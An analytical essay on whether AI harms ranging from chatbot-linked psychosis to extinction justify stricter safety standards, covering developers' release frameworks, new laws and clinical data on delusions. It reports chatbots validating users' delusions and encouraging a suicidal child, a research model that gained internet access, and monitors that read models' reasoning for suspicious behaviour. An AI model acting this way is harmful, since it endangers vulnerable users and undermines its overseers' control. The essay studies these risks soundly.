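# Do the Possible Harms of Advanced AI, from Psychosis to Extinction, Justify Stricter Safety Standards?

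## What is the disagreement about?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) release their models under safety standards that they have largely written themselves. A safety standard is anything that a law or the company's own policy requires a developer to do or show before and during deployment. Deployment means making a model available for use, inside the company or to the public. More than a billion people now use AI systems. Critics of the current standards point to harms of very different sizes. Some chatbot users have psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that appear or worsen during heavy use. This is informally called AI psychosis, which is not a diagnosis. Some people who build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, think a later one could kill everybody.

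The argument about extinction reached a wide public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed the post and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Martindale's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown, while the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, the US president and the Chinese authorities dismissed the fears.

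### The case for stricter standards, and the reply

The case has four premises:

1. Some harms that AI can cause are severe, widespread or both.
2. The probability of those harms is not negligible.
3. The standards that developers follow today do not reduce that probability enough.
4. Stricter standards would reduce it further, at a cost worth paying.

Anyone who accepts all four should want stricter standards. People who defend something like the present arrangement answer with three premises of their own:

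1. Serious failures are rare.
2. The benefits of AI are large.
3. Strict standards are costly, because they delay those benefits or withhold them.

They conclude that society should accept some failures as the price of a very useful technology.

To claim that failures are rare is to dispute the premise that the probability of harm is not negligible. Messer (2026) flatly denies that extinction will happen, writing in *The death of humanity* that it "is not coming" and that "the most magical age in human history" is. By contrast, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. AI psychosis can't be flatly denied, since cases exist; Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a series of them from one large medical center. Opponents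 of stricter standards who call it rare concede the harm but argue that too few people suffer it for the harm to outweigh the benefits.

Part of the disagreement is about how probable a disaster has to be before it stops being negligible. The philosopher Bales points to NASA, whose engineers look for failures plausible enough to explore or mitigate, without waiting for proof that a mission will fail. That seems right as a rule for deciding what to study, but justifying a binding and expensive standard presumably takes more than plausibility.

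The fourth premise, that stricter standards would do more good than harm, is weaker if AI has large benefits or the rules are burdensome. Advocates of stricter standards mostly accept that the benefits are large. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, acknowledge in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that today's models have done substantial good, for instance in medical diagnosis. They object that no such benefit could justify the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes the point with a story about a taxi. The driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger declines. Häggström admits that a new model may do far more good than saving five minutes,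 and that nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case. The first admission is important because people do accept real risks of death for large benefits, as in surgery. But the possible loss is also far larger, since AI could kill eight billion people rather than the few in a car.

The reply barely addresses the third premise, that current standards do too little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and finds that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established frameworks and may undermine them. This shows a gap between AI and older industries, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is too high. Testing has certainly missed some failures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's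 Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, a failure that looks obvious in hindsight.

Competition may also hold standards down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that the head of each main AI company wants to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would oust its head (Fortune, 2026). If Russell is right, voluntary standards will stay lower than the companies would choose if their rivals had to meet the same standards, and only a rule that binds all of them can fix that. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, wants "an FDA for AI", named after the US drug regulator. Companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it (Fortune, 2025).

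Tegmark and Russell each combine harms from both ends of the range in a single argument. Tegmark complained to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that US companies were lobbying against binding standards despite an uproar over hacking and over AI "driving people to psychosis and self-harm". According to the columnist Koch, Russell cites transcripts in which a chatbot offers to keep a suicidal child company during the suicide, then demands proof, before a system is deployed, that the risk of losing control of it is below a strict threshold.

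An advocate who combines the severity of extinction with the evidence for chatbot harms has not established the first two premises for any single harm. Chatbot harms are real, but each is far smaller than a catastrophe, and the probability of extinction is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this mistake. They say outright that small social harms now are not their reason for expecting larger ones later, and they stress that AI psychosis has persisted despite the companies' efforts to stop it, which is relevant to the third premise.

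Some critics of the industry reject both sides' framing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons. This disagreement concerns which harms belong in the first premise, and someone could agree with Lennard and still want much stricter rules.

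### Rates and counts

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A product can therefore count as safe and still hurt someone. Nobody can make a chatbot perfectly safe, but that doesn't settle how much risk is tolerable.

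Much of the talk about rare failures confuses rates with counts. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and, in a year, triggers a severe delusional episode in one of every 100,000. The rate is 0.001%, but the count is 10,000 people.

Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot needs to know the rate of harm, while a regulator deciding whether to require a safeguard needs to know how many cases of harm it would prevent. A large number of cases does not settle the disagreement in the critics' favor, because a billion users also multiply the benefits, leaving the ratio of benefit to harm unchanged. But a safeguard that a developer pays for once, such as a better test before release, is worth more when there are more users. A test that halved the rate would spare 5,000 people a year if the chatbot had a billion users, and five if it had a million.

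An average rate also doesn't show who is most at risk. If all 10,000 episodes occurred among ten million vulnerable users, the rate in that group would be one in 1,000, a hundred times the average. AI psychosis may be concentrated in a similar way. Of the cases that Dolan describes, 61% involved people in their first episode of psychosis, although a hospital's patients are not a representative sample of chatbot users. The ISO/IEC guide uses the term "vulnerable consumer" for people at greater risk because of age or mental condition, among other things, and recommends that standard-writers give them particular consideration.

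The risk of extinction can't be measured as a rate among users, because extinction happens to everyone or to no one. Häggström calculates that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. A product that independently killed one person in every million would have the same expected toll, but it would almost certainly kill about 8,000 people, whereas the model would almost certainly kill nobody. Häggström takes the figure seriously but declines to base a prohibition on it alone, because decision theorists have never agreed on how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

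The risk per release also needs to be converted into a total. Häggström points out that if a 2% chance of extinction were acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's model. If each release carried a 2% chance, the cumulative chance would pass 50% at the 35th release.

### Four scales of harm

It helps to ask four separate questions about a harm's severity: how many people it affects, how badly, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the victims chose the exposure. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Shift reproduces in *PILLAR 2*, the severity of a company's impact depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character", meaning how grave it is, how many people it reaches and whether a remedy can put it right. Article 7 of the EU AI Act, which governs how the European Commission may add uses to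 the law's list of high-risk AI, covers all four questions. Its criteria include a harm's intensity, its ability to affect many people, how easily it can be reversed, and whether people can reasonably opt out. Under the article, damage to health or safety never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also weigh the size and likelihood of the benefit, so the law takes account of the reply's main point.

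The table places three harms on these scales. The second and third are catastrophic harms, meaning mass deaths or comparable damage, up to and including extinction.

| | Psychological harm from a chatbot | Large cyber or biological attack with AI's help | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people? | One user at a time, plus family and others nearby; the total grows with the number of users | Thousands to millions, possibly more | Everyone |
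| How badly? | From passing distress to psychosis or suicide | From lost services and money to mass death | Death |
| Can anyone undo it? | Often, with treatment; never after a suicide | Computer systems yes, in time; deaths no | No, and nobody remains to learn from the mistake |
| Did the victims choose the exposure? | Partly: they chose the chatbot, often without knowing the risk, and some are children or already ill | No; many may never have used AI | No |

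"Mass psychosis", in which a large part of a population loses touch with reality together, would put psychological harm much further along the first scale. Some people fear this outcome, but nobody has observed it. Even the 10,000 episodes in the invented example would be separate illnesses scattered among a billion people, which is a serious public-health problem but a different kind.

The reply works best for chatbots, where the person at risk also gets the benefit and can usually stop. A victim of an engineered pandemic never accepted the risk in exchange for a benefit. Häggström makes this point about extinction, saying that the taxi driver at least asked the passengers, while AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. But he also sees a problem with requiring each person's consent. If everyone affected had a veto, no large project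 could go ahead, and without a veto, the consent is not the kind a patient gives a doctor. He settles for democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand the subject, and he thinks no country has that yet.

### Should "safety" include psychological harm?

For most of their field's history, safety engineers would have left the first column of that table almost empty. System safety, the discipline of reducing the risks of complex systems to an acceptable level, became widespread in industries such as nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and the 1980s. Its practitioners counted deaths, injuries, damaged property and, later, environmental damage. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) attributes this focus partly to the systems of that period, which followed fixed rules within one domain, and this limited the kinds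 of harm they could do. It adds that physical harm is easier to observe and measure, and that everyone agrees it is bad. Practitioners considered mental strain mainly as a cause of accidents, as when a crowded cockpit display slows a pilot's reactions.

The standard definition of harm also used to emphasize physical injury. In the 1999 edition of the ISO/IEC guide, which Electropedia's *harm* (2013) reproduces, the definition begins with "physical injury or damage to the health of people". The 2014 edition drops the word "physical". Since "damage to the health of people" can include mental illness, even the old wording may have covered more harms than engineers applied it to.

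Worry about chatbots in particular goes back at least to September 2023, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Will AI make us crazy?* raised mental health as a neglected subject in AI safety. Fearnley and colleagues want safety assessors to count psychological harm whether or not it leads to a physical accident. They define it as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes brief frustration as well as the onset or worsening of a mental illness. They argue that requiring a diagnosis would detach the definition from what users experience. Under this definition, a chatbot that frustrates users is not necessarily unsafe, because the assessor must still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

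Their worked example is a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering. The assessor puts an unwanted event in the middle, here a chatbot producing toxic content. Causes go on the left, such as poor monitoring by the developer, and consequences go on the right, such as major or minor psychological harm. Measures that could prevent the event, such as more adversarial testing, go between the causes and the event. Measures that could lessen the consequences, such as limits on how much a person can use the chatbot, go between the event and the consequences. The example is a simple illustration without probabilities, so it shows where psychological harm would enter an assessment but doesn't estimate the risk, which is harder.

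The proposal excludes systemic harms such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy, which several government bodies and research institutes wanted "AI safety" to include. Fearnley and colleagues argue that these harms build up slowly through politics, culture and economics, and that safety assessors have no workable method for tracing them to a system. They also worry that including these harms would make the word "safety" lose its meaning. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that safety had come to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace-safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers.

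Their main precedent is social media. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and Australia's parliament voted in 2024 to bar children under 16 from social media, largely out of concern for their mental health. European lawmakers have since extended product liability to psychological harm. *Liability for defective products*, a European Parliament summary, describes a directive that treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for "medically recognised damage to psychological health" if the product reaches the market after 9 December 2026. This is close to the medical threshold that Fearnley and colleagues wanted to avoid, because a user could bring a claim over a documented psychosis but not over distress alone. Claimants must ordinarily prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, although a court may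 accept proof of likelihood where full proof is excessively difficult.

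## What must developers show before they release a model today?

For the most part, a developer must show its own reviewers that a model meets rules the developer wrote. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish such rules and follow them, but neither sets a maximum probability of disaster.

OpenAI has two sets of rules. Its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* covers the dangers the company considers most serious. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, applies parts of the same approach to legal duties in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and a separate compliance document. Google DeepMind has only its *Frontier Safety Framework*, according to a comparison by the website TensorFeed.

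### From the first test to release

The leading companies follow roughly the same steps before they release a model, and OpenAI describes them in the most detail. OpenAI runs tests that stand in for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software. It treats a single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools or prompting can bring out abilities that a test missed.

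Next, OpenAI compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. The governance framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, not just the tests, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it.

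OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the associated risks. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI promises to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because most of it dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still hypothetical.

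In the internal review that follows, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The reviewers consider the risk that remains after safeguards, and OpenAI does not deploy the model if that risk is above an acceptable level. But the governance framework gives no number for "acceptable", and it allows OpenAI to consult outside experts without requiring it.

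OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds two requirements. They followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training. OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also reviews a model before staff may use it and again before the public may. The earlier review is important because a model can do damage inside a company even if the company never releases it.

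After release, OpenAI looks for problems through automated detection, human review and investigations. Before release, it also monitors its strongest models when they use tools during training and evaluations. The monitoring system reads the models' written reasoning and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. The safeguard is voluntary, and OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

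Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, the company reviews a safety case before publicly launching a model that has reached one of these levels. It extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic relies more on periodic reports. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. In the August 2026 report, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models (those whose goals differ from what their developers intended) from "very low" to "low". It also described a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic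 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy promised more than it does now. It committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by a person who led the rewrite, acknowledges that Anthropic had let people see the earlier policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", although the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments.

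### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The worry behind this threshold is that models that help to build their successors could speed up AI development until new dangers arrive faster than safeguards. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
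2. It observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one year. If more computing power and better algorithms would normally make training nine times as effective over a year, progress at double the rate would make it 81 times as effective, because the ninefold gain would happen twice. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough.

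Anthropic met the threshold because its wording includes "or expects". The company judged in the system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But Anthropic doesn't identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects.

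The call had been close for months. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which saw unredacted data, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards "not yet". Acting on expectations is probably the safer rule, because a measured speed-up reflects research that has already happened, but outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen.

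Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to five things:

- ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- complete logs of critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behavior by staff or models;
- systematic tests of its models' behavior and tendencies;
- an internal team that finds ways around its safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
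- public reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert body.

Anthropic met its goal for the internal team on 6 October, before announcing that it had reached the threshold, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry include something closer to a test for release. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders or well-funded states could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations alone. It does promise to require such an argument, and to delay if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That condition seems hard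 to meet while several companies are close together at the frontier.

Anthropic then went beyond those five commitments. On 30 November, its chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that delay could grow (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Amodei calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is some evidence against Russell's fear that investors would punish restraint, although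 a short delay is a weak test of it.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. If the baseline is the models already released, a company can argue that withholding its own would achieve little, because anyone who wanted dangerous help could get it elsewhere. This argument is sometimes good, for example when criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards.

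But this baseline rises with every release. Suppose a new model may add up to 10% to the existing risk. The first release can bring the total to 1.1 times the original level, and the next company measures its 10% from there. After ten such releases, the risk is about 2.6 times the original, though every company has followed the rule. Each company can also justify its release by pointing to the others' models, even if they would all be safer holding back together.

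When developers measure risk against a fixed baseline, a model that is barely more dangerous than last month's can still cross a threshold. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best models of 2023.

A company may still consider its competitors when it decides what to do about a threshold. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must announce the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to approve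 a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic must also describe how its competitors compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. These conditions make this reasoning visible, but they don't limit how far the total risk can rise.

### How independent graders scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so some of the shortfall was common to all of them. Almost no company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate.

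The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents. In the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent extinction or a permanent loss of control.

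Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework, so they don't cover the current rules. The first set also covers only what companies wrote. A company could raise its score by improving its document without changing its behavior. It could also behave more cautiously than its document requires, as Anthropic did in November.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Binding? | Main requirement |
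|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
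| Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York | Yes | Have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts |
| US pre-release testing | Voluntary on paper | Give the government early access to top models |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |

SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". This kind of law is weaker against a company with a vague or modest framework, which has less to violate. Companies can also change their frameworks. OpenAI has 30 days after a material change to its governance framework to publish the change and its reasons.

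The other two state laws tighten reporting requirements more than the safety standard developers must meet. Under the RAISE Act, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports.

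The EU goes furthest. Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and must justify its choice, which the Commission then reviews.

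In the United States, it is unclear whether developers need federal approval to release a model. An executive order of June 2026 gives the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful models before release, as Channels TV reported. The order describes a voluntary framework and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that a licensing system exists in practice. If so, outsiders can't tell what a developer must show to pass, because the administration has refused to release information about the framework.

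The White House accord is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government has considered giving it legal force. OpenAI says in a policy statement that it wants mandatory national safety requirements. Several bills are pending in Congress.

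### Where psychological harm fits

Almost none of these rules would stop a company from releasing a model because it feeds users' delusions. One reason is how they define severe harm. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident", and SB 53 uses a similar test. Fifty-one suicides after 51 separate conversations would presumably not count. Anthropic limits its policy to harms such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social impacts.

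The risk category closest to chatbot-related psychosis is harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework covers it, and Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for it in September 2025. Both companies focus mainly on people who use a model to change others' beliefs, for instance in an election, but a chatbot can agree with a user's delusion without anyone directing it to. OpenAI also calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no tiers for it, and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

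OpenAI tests for psychological harm before release. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies, including psychosis and mania, to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Neither of its frameworks sets a score on these tests that would block a release. The reviewers may well take a bad result seriously, but no published rule requires them to.

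The companion-chatbot laws come closest to setting a binding condition for release. Under California's SB 243, an operator can't let a companion chatbot talk with users without a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including by referring users to crisis services. New York's law also requires a procedure to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. Neither law sets a success rate for the procedure or mentions delusions.

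*The Other Half of AI Safety*, an essay of May 2026, claims that AI models refuse requests about bioweapons but redirect users when the risk is to mental health. This is broadly correct about bioweapons. Anthropic, for instance, runs separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it pays outsiders to look for ways around them. The claim about mental health is only partly right. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, as it explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), so a user who asks for a suicide method should get a refusal too. A user who describes suicidal feelings is redirected, with sympathy and a referral to a crisis line, but a flat refusal to talk could leave someone in danger with nobody to turn to.

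OpenAI's release rules treat the two kinds of harm even more differently. Its framework bars the release of a model with High biological capability until the safeguards are adequate, but sets no threshold for a model that reinforces delusions. One defense of this difference is that a company can correct a chatbot's behavior after release, while nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. That is a good reason to set the strictest requirements for catastrophic harms, but a weaker reason to set none for psychological harms, because OpenAI already tests for them and a user may die before the correction comes.

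## How often do chatbots trigger or worsen psychosis?

Nobody knows how often chatbots trigger or worsen psychosis. Clinicians have documented dozens of cases, and AI companies have counted worrying conversations, but no study has measured how many people developed psychosis, or got worse, because of a chatbot. The existing figures make it very unlikely that chatbots have driven a large part of any population into psychosis, but thousands of cases a year worldwide are still possible.

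Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its best-known symptoms are delusions (fixed false beliefs) and hallucinations. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) notes that accounts of AI psychosis mention delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking.

### What the companies counted

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy). ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), so 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

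These are people who seemed unwell while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Someone with long-standing schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT they are being followed would presumably count, even if the chatbot answered perfectly. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people may show signs week after week.

Sharma and colleagues studied the chatbot's side as well, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic explains that a Claude model filtered out purely technical exchanges and rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, from "none" to "severe". The researchers checked these ratings against human judgments. The model rated the potential for reality distortion as severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, or roughly 1,150 in the sample.

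"Severe" includes confirming a delusion, but also agreeing, without caveats, that a worried user has a rare disease, which is bad medical advice unrelated to psychosis. The researchers saw only the conversations, so they usually couldn't tell whether a user came to believe anything false. They did find a group of about 50 instances in which users seemed to have adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships.

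### What the hospitals recorded

The cases Dolan reported on come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions and checked medical records to find out how common this was, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 for words related to AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and two of them read the notes and discarded incidental matches. From 215,712 patients, this left 73:

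- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis, which the researchers classed as AI psychosis;
- 28 had delusions that involved AI, but no documented chatbot use;
- 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for instance to look for recipes.

The researchers then classified the 28 cases of AI psychosis by the chatbot's role. In 18, the chatbot validated distorted ideas and so amplified symptoms the patient already had. In six, it became the subject of the delusion. It seemed to set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and one case fitted no category.

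Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, a much larger share than in either of the other groups. But 25 of the 28 had a history of taking psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 did too, although some may have first been prescribed it during this episode. Many of the 17 may already have been developing an illness when they started using the chatbot.

An earlier Danish study covered a wider range of harms. The researchers searched the September 2022 to June 2025 records of 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and judged that the notes on 38 of them were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the main problem for only 11 of the 38. Others had problems such as suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or mania. Aarhus University's *New research* adds that some patients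 used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness. The researchers counted 32 such patients, nearly as many as showed signs of harm.

*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a forensic psychiatrist in California who evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in one year. In two of them, she found delusional thinking that a chatbot had intensified before the crime. That is a high proportion, but the group is so unusual that the rate can't be extended to anyone else. The cases do show that the harm can reach people other than the user.

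### What young adults reported

Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. Of the 952 people in the analysis, 846 had used generative AI. On a standard screening questionnaire, 241 of these users scored at elevated risk of psychosis and 605 at low risk. Both groups then said whether they agreed with 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI.

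Depending on the statement, 13.3% to 30.7% of the elevated-risk group agreed, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of the low-risk group. For example, 25.3% of those at elevated risk agreed that "AI has shown me how others are trying to control my actions", compared with 6.1% of those at low risk.

These percentages are hundreds of times higher than those from companies and hospitals, mainly because agreeing with a statement is a much weaker sign of illness than having a psychotic episode. The most popular statement described AI systems as an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which plenty of people believe without being ill. The screening questionnaire is also broad. It placed 28% of the whole sample at elevated risk, and a high score only makes it more likely that a clinician would confirm the risk. Because it asks about unusual experiences, it's not surprising that high scorers report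 more of them with AI.

### Why the rates don't fit together

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | About 800 million weekly users | One week | 0.07% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 1.5 million conversations | One week | 0.08% |
| Danish records, described by Aarhus University | Patients with notes suggesting any mental harm from a chatbot | 53,974 psychiatric patients | Almost three years | 0.07% (delusions: 0.02%) |
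| Bergson and colleagues | Patients with notes describing psychosis that a chatbot worsened | 215,712 patients | Over three years | 0.013% |
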